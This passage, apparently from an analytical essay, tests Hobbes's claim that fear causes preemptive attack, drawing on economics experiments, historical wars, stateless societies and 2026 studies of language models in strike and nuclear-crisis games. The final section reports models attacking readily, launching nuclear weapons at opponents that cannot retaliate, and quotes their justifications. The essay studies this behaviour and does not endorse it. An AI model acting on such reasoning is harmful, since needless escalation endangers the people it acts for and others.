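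The threshold does not predict which version will have the most attacks. It was highest in the 2016 experiment, where striking was hardest to justify, yet far more people struck than in 2017. People may have been responding to the share of their money they could lose, which was four fifths in 2016, two thirds in 2013 and half in 2017, but three experiments with different procedures cannot settle this. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* also suggests that a larger possible loss makes people more willing to attack, and recommends varying the loss within a single experiment.

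In the 2013 experiment, about 4% of people attacked when they had nothing to fear, far less than the 18% needed to justify a strike. If everyone had known this and cared only about their average winnings, nobody else would have had a reason to attack and fear would not have spread. So the other players who struck must have overestimated how many people were spiteful, expected others to be afraid, or been willing to pay something to avoid the worst outcome. The results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

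### The first-strike game

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, found evidence for the first explanation. In their first-strike game, two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and cannot strike back. The attacker gains no money. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and in the worst case up to 80% of the players struck.

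More rounds give fear more chances to cause an attack. If a player has a 10% chance of panicking in each round, he has about a 65% chance of panicking at least once in ten rounds. But repeated play also lets people learn from each other's restraint, and Abbink and de Haan found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. This supports Kavka's point that years without fighting would calm people down, if they get through the early rounds.

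### Arms races

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to the first-strike game. They put 228 students at Monash University into pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one weapon for AU$1. In any round, a player could pay AU$1.50 to strike. A strike by the player with more weapons ruined the victim, who lost all past earnings, 90% of future lottery earnings and the ability to strike. If both players had the same number of weapons, a strike ruined both, and a strike by the player with fewer ruined only the striker.

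| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's weapons | 13 of 29 (44.8%) |
| Neither player sees the other's weapons | 3 of 29 (10.3%) |
| Weapons visible, one player starts half a weapon ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Weapons visible, one player starts half a weapon ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (26.9%) |

In the first version, 12 pairs bought a weapon at every opportunity, so neither player got ahead and nobody struck. They spent AU$12 each on weapons they never used. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and in 13 of those pairs the leader struck, nine times immediately.

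A leader had nothing to fear at that moment, because an opponent with fewer weapons could ruin only himself. Most of these strikes therefore look preventive, aimed at someone who might catch up. The three in the last round, when there was nothing left to protect, look more like spite. Hobbes called anticipation the most reasonable way to be safe, and in this game striking first could also be the cheapest. A strike cost AU$1.50 once, whereas a player who wanted to be sure of staying ahead had to spend AU$1 in every round.

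Hiding the weapons prevented most strikes. One player was ahead in 16 of the pairs in that version, but neither player knew it and nobody in those pairs struck. All three strikes ruined both players, and one attacker later said the strike had been a mistake. The students still spent about as much on weapons as before. Most of those who bought weapons in the first two versions said they wanted to avoid being deactivated, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate somebody else.

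These results suggest that openness doesn't always make people safer. It may reassure them about another party's intentions, but it can also show them when that party is weak enough to attack safely. Hiding strength deterred attacks here because striking an equal or stronger opponent was suicidal. It would be less useful among delegates that could lose little from a failed attack.

When one player started half a weapon ahead, the two could never be equal, and strikes became much more common. Small gaps were the most dangerous. Players could buy only one weapon per round, so a lead of half a weapon could disappear in one round, but a lead of one and a half could not. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were half a weapon apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half. The numbers are small, but they fit Hobbes's view that near-equals are dangerous to one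 another and that a party far stronger than the rest has less to fear from them.

Trade reduced the share of pairs in which a player struck from 70% to 26.9%. In each round of this version, players who agreed on how to divide AU$7 received that money instead of their lottery winnings, which always totalled less. A strike ended all future deals. The players nearly always agreed, usually on equal shares, and having more weapons hardly improved a player's share. But they did not spend significantly less on weapons than the unequal pairs who couldn't trade. This is one of the more encouraging results for delegates, because they would trade constantly. However, the effect depends on each side expecting the other to remain a useful partner, and a delegate that could seize everything its victim owned would have less to lose by attacking.

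### Preventive war and promises

In the arms-race game, a leader might have feared either a later attack or the cost of staying ahead. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) removed the fear of attack. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer, and only the declining player can start a war. War costs each side 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

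Fighting at once is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage. He can promise more for the second, but by then he will be stronger and have no reason to pay. In the experiment, rising players offered an average of about half a token in the second stage. Two self-interested players would always go to war, even though both could do better by agreeing. The students fought in the first stage 56.6% of the time.

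When the rising player's promise for the second stage was binding, the rate of war fell to 44.3%, but in theory it should have fallen to zero. One reason for the gap is that many rising players promised too little. Binding promises helped mainly when they were generous. The declining player still fought 31.8% of the time when offered at least 11 tokens over the two stages, compared with 59.8% when offered less.

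Letting the players exchange messages for two minutes before each round reduced war further, to 28.9%, although nothing they wrote was binding. Playing with the same partner throughout reduced it to 37.4%. In both versions, the rising player's formal announcement of a plan for the second stage made little difference. The messages seem to have worked by helping players agree on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 followed by none. Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words is too strong for these students, though many still fought.

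Raising the cost of war reduced fighting about as much as conversation did. When fighting cost each side 9 tokens instead of 5, the rate fell to 26.8%, and it was close to zero in later rounds. When fighting cost only 1 token, the rate rose to 71.8%. If delegates could attack with little loss to themselves, keeping the peace would depend more on commitments between them.

People can also try to earn trust by taking a small risk first. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Andrew Kydd's theory of how this works. Each player is either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, preferring exploitation. Neither knows which kind the other is. They play twice, with less at stake the first time. A hostile player will cooperate in the first round if the stake is tiny, so as to exploit the other player in the second, while a benign player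 will be afraid to cooperate if the first stake is large. Kydd showed that there is always a stake in between at which only benign players cooperate, however little the players trust each other at the start.

Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted, but benign players cooperated much less than they should have. They were also much less likely to cooperate if they began with little trust, though their initial level of trust should not have mattered. So Hobbes's first performer would gain something by starting with a modest step, but among people this would not reliably end the suspicion.

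### Students, small sums and a single button

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were university students, with the equivalent of a few dollars or a few dozen dollars at risk. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* acknowledges that its students came from a rich, educated and democratic society with strong norms against aggression. Results varied even among similar students. In 2017, 30% of the men attacked but only 5% of the women, whereas the earlier experiments had found no significant difference between the sexes. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of how many people would strike in a real state of nature.

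Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A student may attack a stranger because nobody will really suffer, or may wait because losing 500 yen is not a disaster. Comparisons between versions are more reliable, since the players in each version came from similar backgrounds and risked similar sums. If students were pressing the button carelessly, they should also have done so in the version with only one working button, but almost nobody pressed it in that version.

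The more serious limitation is that the preemptive strike game gives players so few options. They cannot run away, as Montesquieu expected frightened people to do. They cannot lock their doors, ask the other player what he intends, or call for help. The victim can never retaliate, because the rules disable his button. The rules therefore make guarding worse than striking first, which Hobbes had to argue for (premise 5). The game shows that many people will strike when they have no defence, but not how often people are in that position. When Abbink and colleagues gave players other options, such as matching an opponent's weapons, trading or talking, many pairs used them to avoid a fight.

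### Living under an enforcer

None of these games has a sovereign, but the version with one working button resembles part of Hobbes's solution because one player is completely disarmed. The armed player almost always left the disarmed player alone, so disarming people can remove a reason to attack them. But the armed player had nothing to gain by attacking, while a ruler would usually have a great deal to gain by attacking disarmed subjects.

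People in laboratory experiments have found it hard to create protection for themselves. Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, let players contribute to a system of property rights that would benefit all of them. When the players couldn't commit in advance, they contributed nothing. Hampton illustrated this difficulty with Hume's meadow.

*Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) tested Nozick's idea that people would form protective associations. Players could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder, and in the main version they could also form groups and pool those resources. The groups did not make people more cooperative and may have made conflict worse. A group that can protect its members can also help them plunder outsiders, which is a problem for the first step of Nozick's argument, before any agency has become dominant.

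Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, supplied a government instead of waiting for one to emerge. In each of 30 rounds, the ten students in each group chose to be producers or predators. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators lived on what they could take. Without a government, an average of slightly more than seven of the ten were predators in the last ten rounds. In one of the three groups, producers spent so little time on defence that everyone became a predator in two rounds and produced nothing.

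In the other sessions, Duffy and Kim picked an eleventh student at random to decide how much time all producers had to spend on defence. These students soon settled on 80% of producers' time, at which production earned more than predation. The average number of predators in the last ten rounds fell to 0.57 out of ten. According to the model behind the game, the group would then produce more than twice as much as under anarchy, but only a fifth of what it could produce if nobody needed defence.

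This is strong evidence that a central decision can stop people from preying on one another, but the student in charge was very unlike Hobbes's sovereign. He punished nobody, and his power was closer to a law that makes everyone lock their doors than to a police force. He also earned the same as a producer and could not profit by abusing his position, so Locke's objection to absolute rulers did not apply. Because the predators were after gain, the experiment shows that an enforcer can make theft unprofitable, but not whether one could also calm people who attack out of fear.

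The peace depended on keeping the defence high. All three students in charge tried lowering it from 80% to 70%, hoping the others would keep producing and everyone would earn more. Each time, four to eight of the ten players became predators in the same round.

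## The historical record of preemptive wars and stateless societies

History is a better guide than laboratory experiments to what people do when the danger is real, because governments and families that strike first risk lives. However, nobody can rerun a war without the fear to see whether it would still have happened. The record includes wars between states and descriptions of stateless societies by anthropologists and historians since Hobbes's time.

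### Reiter's count

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter asked how often fear of an imminent attack has started a war. He called a war preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected the other side to attack soon. Among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found three: the First World War in 1914, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began by attacking Egypt.

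Even these three are disputed. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND monograph, describes two motives among German generals in 1914. Their preemptive motive was to beat France before Russia finished mobilising, because they thought they could defeat either country but not both together. They also had a preventive motive, because they thought Russia was industrialising so fast that it would soon be too strong to defeat. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the powers went to war less from fear of a first strike than to keep their commitments to allies. Betts (2003), in an essay also called *Striking First*, thinks China feared an American attack that almost certainly would not have come.

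The German generals were also wrong about the first-strike advantage. They expected attackers to overwhelm defenders, but machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defence. A mistaken belief in a first-strike advantage can therefore be enough to make a fearful party attack.

Reiter argues that preemptive wars are rare because leaders know a crisis can push both sides towards striking, and use diplomacy to avoid a war that neither wants. An attacker also risks losing its allies. In October 1973 Israel learned hours ahead that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but its prime minister, Golda Meir, refused to strike first because she expected to need American help.

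Betts adds that governments can rarely tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or only taking precautions, so they wait. Hobbes thought the same uncertainty was a reason to strike first. Under the threshold formula, both could be right. If a needless war would do a state three times as much harm as striking a real attacker first would prevent, the state should wait unless the chance of an attack is above 75%. If striking first would prevent nine times as much harm as a needless war would do, the threshold is only 10%. States can usually survive the first blow, so they are closer to the 75% case.

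### Later counts

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, got a much higher figure by including preventive wars. He used databases of 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 that identify which states were revisionist, meaning they wanted to overturn the status quo. He treated the other states as content with it, and reasoned that a content state that attacks a revisionist one probably does so out of fear.

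| Who attacked whom | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|
| Revisionist attacked contented | 53 | No |
| Contented attacked revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Revisionist attacked revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Contented attacked contented | 2 | Probably |

The share of wars that began from fear is therefore between 19% and 33%, and Lindley's best estimate is 29%. Part of his evidence is that revisionist states had, on average, 70% of the two sides' combined power when they attacked contented ones. Contented states had only 45% when they attacked revisionists, which suggests that they did not freely choose when to attack.

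Lindley's method has some odd results, such as classing the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive. It also cannot separate the two types, because the databases don't record how soon anyone expected an attack. This matters less for Hobbes, whose idea of anticipation covers both. On these figures, fear is a common cause of war, though less common than ambition.

Looser definitions produce longer lists. Flynn's book on preemptive war discusses ten wars from 1805 to 2003, including the American Civil War and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. The RAND monograph includes Japan's attack in a list of eight preventive wars between major powers since 1792, but excludes it from its own, narrower category of attacks made for defensive reasons. Japan wanted to cripple the American fleet, which it feared only because the fleet could interfere with its planned conquest of Southeast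 Asia.

### Israel's first strike in 1967

The Six-Day War is the standard example of a preemptive war. In mid-May 1967, Soviet intelligence told Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria. Egypt asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave the Sinai peninsula and moved between 50,000 and 80,000 troops there within a week. Israel called up its reserves. On 22 May Egypt closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships, and soon afterwards Jordan and Iraq joined the defence treaty between Egypt and Syria. This was partly a security dilemma, in which one party's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed 304 of Egypt's 419 warplanes on the ground. By the end of the war, Israel had captured the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

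Betts considers this the one clearly justified preemptive war, because the evidence of a coming attack was about as good as such evidence ever gets. Israel was 12 kilometres wide in places, and Arab artillery could reach all but one of its air bases. Waiting also strained Israel's economy, because the country could match its neighbours' armies only by calling reservists away from their jobs. Betts thinks the economy could not have stood that for long. Players in the arms-race experiment had a similar reason to strike.

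Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, doubts that the 1967 war was preemptive. He holds that a war can be preemptive only if there is an acute crisis with forces on high alert, the two sides are roughly equal in strength, and both have offensive weapons that a first strike could destroy. He accepts that the sides were roughly equal and on alert. But he argues that the crisis had eased after 23 May, when Israel's cabinet postponed military action and sent its foreign minister abroad for talks. Egypt had its strongest armoured division in defensive positions and was due to send its vice president to Washington on 7 June. Israel had also been building concrete shelters since the 1956 war to protect its fighters from attack, and Kurtulus assumes that they were ready by 1967.

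If he is right about the shelters, Egypt had more reason than Israel to fear losing its air force in a surprise attack, yet Egypt did not strike. The historian Michael Oren believes Egypt had decided to attack but Soviet pressure stopped it. Roland Popp disputes this, and Kurtulus finds Popp's criticism convincing.

There is also evidence that Israel had other motives. At the height of the crisis, its government prepared to seize Gaza as a bargaining chip for reopening the strait, which suggests that it did not expect a general invasion at any moment. Several leaders seem to have worried most that Israel's neighbours would stop fearing it, which is a preventive motive. The timing may have depended as much on the United States as on Egypt, because the United States had been restraining Israel and became less firm in early June.

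Israel gained a great deal of territory, but that does not show that it fought for territory, since an attacker that wanted only safety might have taken the same land. To separate the motives, we would need to know whether Israel would have attacked if it had been sure that nobody would attack it. Researchers could test this with students by using a version of the preemptive strike game in which only one button worked, but there is no equivalent test for the 1967 war.

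### Why a low count can mislead

Preemptive wars may be rare because states have worked hard to avoid needing them. In the 1950s, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned about American bombers based near the Soviet Union, much as Ellsberg did about missiles in Europe. Both superpowers later put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Reiter's count leaves out any wars this prevented and includes only cases where precautions failed or nobody took them. Because of this selection problem, the count cannot show that fear is harmless, and the amount governments spent on silos and submarines suggests they thought it was dangerous.

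The same problem affects tests of the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that wars are more common when attack is easier than defence. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, judged the support for this idea to be decidedly mixed. We would expect mixed results if the idea is wrong, but also if states protect themselves most carefully when attack is easiest.

Another reason preemptive wars are rare is that a government planning an attack tries to hide it, so its victim may have no chance to strike first. Betts notes that the United States could reasonably have attacked the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor if it had found them.

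But precautions don't explain every case of restraint. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and anyone could see that the Soviet Union would eventually get them. Hobbes's preventive reasoning implied that the United States should attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Department of Defense, attributes the American restraint mainly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars, although the Soviet army's ability to overrun Western Europe must have mattered too. Some officials argued for a preventive war in the early 1950s. Stalin died in 1953, and by the early 1970s China, another proposed target, had become a tacit ally. Attacking them would have killed an enormous number of people to remove threats that faded or never led to an attack.

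The history of wars between states therefore shows that parties with no sovereign can avoid attacking each other for decades, at least when they can survive a first strike. It is less clear whether they did so without any common power. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, said after the Six-Day War that he would have urged his government to fight sooner if not for American messages. The United States was not a sovereign over Israel, but it could leave Israel worse off for striking first.

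### Feud in Iceland and among the Nuer

Norse settlers in Iceland founded a national assembly, the Althing, in about 930. For more than three centuries the country had laws and courts but no king, police or army. If a court convicted a killer, the victim's family had to enforce the judgment. A killer who refused to settle could become an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without penalty. Farmers chose a chieftain to support them in disputes and could switch to another, much like the clients of Nozick's protection agencies. The economist David Friedman, in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), points out that a victim too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to someone stronger.

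William Ian Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990) describes feuds in which each side kept a rough score and expected to take turns, while neighbours pressed both to accept arbitration and compensation. A killer had to announce the killing soon afterwards, and concealing it was a shameful crime. This rule discouraged killing by stealth, and premise 1 (equal vulnerability) rests partly on the possibility of such killings. Avengers might target a more important relative instead of the killer, which gave families reason to restrain their hotheads but also gave people who had harmed nobody reason to be afraid.

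The system broke down in the thirteenth century. A few families acquired most of the chieftaincies and fought open battles, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway. Friedman estimated that even in the last violent half-century, the rate of killing was about the same as the American murder rate of the 1970s. His figures depend on sagas, which may leave out the deaths of unimportant people. The Icelanders had managed without a sovereign for about 300 years. Hobbes could say that they finally needed one, but the worst fighting came when power was concentrated among a few people, some of whom worked for the Norwegian king.

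The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, had no courts and no chiefs who could give orders. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among them in the 1930s, described their system in *The Nuer* (1940). A man who had killed someone took refuge with a leopard-skin chief, a ritual mediator, who negotiated a payment of 40 to 50 cattle to the victim's family. The chief could not force either side to agree. Close neighbours usually settled because they could not live with a feud, while groups further apart might leave one unresolved for years. Max Gluckman, in *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), added that people married outside their kin group, so many had relatives on both sides who wanted a settlement.

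Evans-Pritchard thought that fear of starting a feud was the main protection for a person's life and property. Here fear discouraged attack, because a dead man's kin could still retaliate, as a missile submarine can after a first strike. In most of the laboratory games, the victim had no way to retaliate.

This protection applied only within a tribe. A Nuer tribe recognised no duty to compensate another tribe, and the Nuer regularly raided the neighbouring Dinka for cattle. Raymond Kelly's *The Nuer Conquest* (1985) estimates that the Nuer expanded their territory about fourfold during the nineteenth century, largely at the Dinka's expense. Kin groups could therefore limit killing among people who had to go on living together while helping them attack outsiders. The Nuer of the 1930s were not fully stateless, since the colonial government had recently sent troops and aircraft against them.

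### How violent stateless societies were

Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), argues that Hobbes was broadly right. At 21 archaeological sites, violence caused an average of 15% of deaths. In 27 stateless societies for which he found annual rates, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year. His figure for twentieth-century Germany, including both world wars, is 144.

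Brian Ferguson replied in *Pinker's List* (2013) that the sites are unrepresentative. Some contained only one violent death, and the list left out many burial grounds with no sign of war. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 21 societies of nomadic hunter-gatherers and found 148 lethal incidents, 69 of them among the Tiwi of Australia. More than half of the 148 involved one killer and one victim, and most arose from causes such as personal quarrels and family disputes rather than war between groups.

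The two sides partly measure different things. Pinker includes farming and herding peoples, who have crops and animals to steal, whereas Fry and Söderberg leave them out. Killing rates in tiny populations also vary widely from year to year, since one killing in a band of 100 people is a rate of 1,000 per 100,000 for that year. Some of the peoples anthropologists found at war had already suffered from contact with states, which brought guns, disease and new goods to fight over.

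A personal quarrel can still be deadly without a state. In *The !Kung San* (1979), Richard Lee counted 22 killings over several decades among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa with a reputation for gentleness. The rate, about 29 per 100,000 people a year, is several times the current world murder rate but far below Pinker's average for war. Such differences between societies suggest that the lack of a state allows a great deal of violence but does not make it inevitable.

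Death rates also do not show why people killed. Much of the violence was revenge, and some was theft. But Pinker quotes a Yanomamö man from the Amazon who said that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust the others, which is very close to what Hobbes meant by diffidence.

The most direct evidence for premise 8 (the sovereign) comes from places where a state arrived within living memory. Lee found that killings among the !Kung became rare after an outside headman began holding court there in 1948, and that people welcomed the court. Pinker cites an Auyana man from New Guinea who said that since the government came, he could eat without looking over his shoulder. These peoples did not create their sovereign by covenant, and colonial governments often killed many people while establishing their rule. But where an outside power stopped the fighting, some of those who had fought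 were relieved, as Hobbes would have expected if they had fought from fear.

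## Experiments with language models that can strike first

Researchers can give an AI system the same choice hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. These experiments use large language models, the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies would probably build delegates on successors to these models. Many of the models tested attack readily, but it is hard to tell whether they do so out of fear.

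### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four models in 320 games. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends when either agent attacks or after 10 periods, but the agents don't know how many periods there will be. Each agent can see its own past choices and explanations but not the other's.

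The prompt ranks the outcomes without putting numbers on them. The best outcome is attacking while the other agent does nothing, followed by mutual restraint and then mutual attack. The worst is doing nothing while the other agent attacks.

Three other versions each changed one feature. One had three agents, one told the agents there would be exactly 10 periods, and one let them post non-binding public messages. Each model played each version 20 times. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls war, and the percentage of agents that attacked.

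| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All games | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 | 49 |
| Three agents | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81.3 | 62 |
| Known end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 | 26 |

The models differed widely in how often they fought. Over all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's, and Sonnet never attacked in the baseline. Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had any experience of the other. Only one of the 29 pairs that got through that period later fought. But 20 of those pairs were Sonnet's and may have been peaceful from the start, so this result may not support Kavka's point that years without fighting calm people down.

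A third agent makes war more likely because one more party might attack. But individual agents also became more likely to attack, and in 33 of the 65 wars all three attacked at once. The rules encouraged this, since one attack ended the game and protected the attacker from both rivals, but outside the game a delegate that destroyed one rival would still have to face the rest.

Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, but agents could read each message only in the following period. With messages, 33 wars began in the first period, compared with 51 in the baseline, so the whole reduction happened before any agent had read a message from the other. Apparently some models waited because they knew they would be able to talk. One GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it a period ahead, which would have removed the fear of a surprise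 attack if anyone could have enforced it.

### Why this game does not isolate fear

The main problem with the experiment is that an agent did best by striking a peaceful partner, so it had a reason to attack even if it had nothing to fear. Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but each period is a prisoner's dilemma. In a game with three agents, GPT-5's stated reasons for attacking included both gain and self-protection. Attacking would bring "my best outcome" if the others did nothing and avoid "my worst" if any of them attacked.

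The prospect of further periods can make waiting worthwhile. With the illustrative prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5 once, while two periods of peace are worth 8. Sonnet reasoned this way when it described an attack as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes".

A known end removes that reason. Each agent expects an attack in the last period, so it has nothing to gain from keeping the peace in the period before, and so on back to the first. All 80 games in this version ended in war, including Sonnet's. A known end would not have this effect in an assurance game, because an agent that expected peace would gain nothing by attacking, even in the last period. The 100% war rate is therefore evidence of how the models respond to temptation. Fear may also have played a part, but only fear that the other agent would give in first.

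It also matters whom the models thought they were facing. Each game seems to have pitted copies of one model against each other without telling them so. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that a model cooperates with a copy of itself because it infers that the two will choose alike, and that it treats a stranger whose choices match its own in the same way. An agent that was sure its opponent would choose as it did could expect only mutual peace or mutual attack. Chupilkin's agents had no such assurance, and in 25 of the 52 baseline wars only one side attacked.

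A test of fear would have to leave a player worse off for attacking a peaceful partner, as the preemptive strike game did with people. Researchers could give a model that game and, as a control, the version in which only one side can strike. Any extra attacks in the two-sided version would come from fear. A third version could tell the model how rarely others had attacked when they had nothing to fear, to see whether it then attacked less. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment with AI models.

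The nearest substitutes are stag hunts, in which players do best by hunting a stag together but any of them can settle for a hare. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two. In the standard version, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both take a hare. If they choose differently, the one with the hare gets 3 and the other gets nothing. By the threshold formula, a player should take the hare if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is more than one third. In the riskier version, the threshold is one quarter.

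*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a four-player stag hunt in which nobody gets the stag if one player defects. Stag hunts remove the gain from betraying a partner, but a player who takes the hare does not destroy anything or disarm anyone. The choice is therefore closer to fleeing out of fear, as Montesquieu described, than to striking first, as Hobbes did.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) gave models many more options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, although the count includes some higher steps that are only threats. No model chose any of the eight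 actions that involved a concession.

The rules rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. A player therefore had reason to escalate whether it was motivated by fear or by gain, as in Chupilkin's game.

In one of the seven scenarios, each side was told that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack, perhaps within hours. Whoever struck first would probably survive, and failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Playing against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, doubted the intelligence and opened by returning its forces to their original positions. It also noted the security dilemma, in which each side might mistake the other's defensive preparations for an attack. Despite the warning about failing to strike first, Claude held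 back at first and eventually won.

Only a handful of games used this scenario, so the difference between the models could be chance. The scenario also shows little about how fear arises, because the prompt presented an attack as almost certain, and a player with almost any threshold for striking first would strike at that level of risk. Across the whole tournament, Gemini on average expected its opponents to be more aggressive than they were, which is some evidence of exaggerated fear. The other two models did not significantly overestimate their opponents' aggression.

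Payne also built in something like Schelling's false alarm. When a side took nuclear action, the simulation sometimes replaced its choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* includes one explanation in which the model argued that conventional forces were unlikely to win back territory and that it risked "being outpaced by their anticipated multi-strike campaign". The first reason concerns recovering a loss and the second concerns being struck, but the game provides no way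 to separate their effects.

### Launching at an opponent that cannot launch

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) was designed to study language, but its setup is close to a one-sided control. Nine models each advised a country in the last round of a scripted contest over a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. In one scenario, the model's side already held 55% of the resource to its opponent's 10%, and could have kept its lead by matching the opponent's strongest conventional attack.

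With English prompts, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every run of this scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. By contrast, people almost never attacked a stranger who could not strike back, though they had to pay to attack, while the models were certain to win without losing anything. Since GPT-5.2 launches every time at an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, its escalation in Payne's crises can be explained without fear.

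Some of the models' explanations resemble Hobbes's reasoning. In one run, Sonnet wrote that launching "eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk". In Hobbes's account, anticipation likewise continues until nobody is left who could be a danger. But a model that destroys a nearly beaten opponent to remove any remaining doubt would be an aggressor in practice, and its neighbours could not reassure it by being weak.

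The language of the prompt also mattered. In the same scenario, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% in English to zero in Japanese and in French. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 53% to 13% in Japanese but rose to 100% in French. Five of the nine models showed no clear effect. If delegates behaved this way, one could be much more dangerous than another built on the same model only because their principals spoke different languages.

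### The same model in three studies

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, varied the countries and the wording, and gave each model every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and actual use in fewer than 2%.

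Some of these scenarios involve fear of being disarmed. In one, an enemy's conventional attacks have already destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and one option is a nuclear first strike for fear of losing the rest. In the example Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to threaten nuclear force instead. Adding a sentence that described the situation as a threat to the country's survival raised the share of nuclear answers by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models. But the added text always mentioned a nuclear strike as well, so the models may have been responding to that suggestion rather than to the danger.

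GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark, reached the tactical nuclear level in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament, and launched in every English run of Touchent's contest. A long game offers more chances to escalate than a single question does, which explains part of the difference. In the benchmark, the model also had to make a recommendation and had no opponent to beat, whereas Touchent told it in the prompt that its leaders expected to win. A delegate's readiness to strike might also depend heavily on how its principal describes the task.

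Answers to the same question often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An opponent who knew all of such a model's instructions could still have trouble predicting what it would do.

Agents can also attack out of need. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o, a much older model, attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages are consistent with only six trials per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with either prompt. Fighting over energy is closer to Eggers's contest over the last of the food than to a preemptive attack. The drop in GPT-4o's attacks is also a reason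 for caution about the other experiments, because Chupilkin and Touchent both told their models that they were playing a game.

### What the models' explanations are worth

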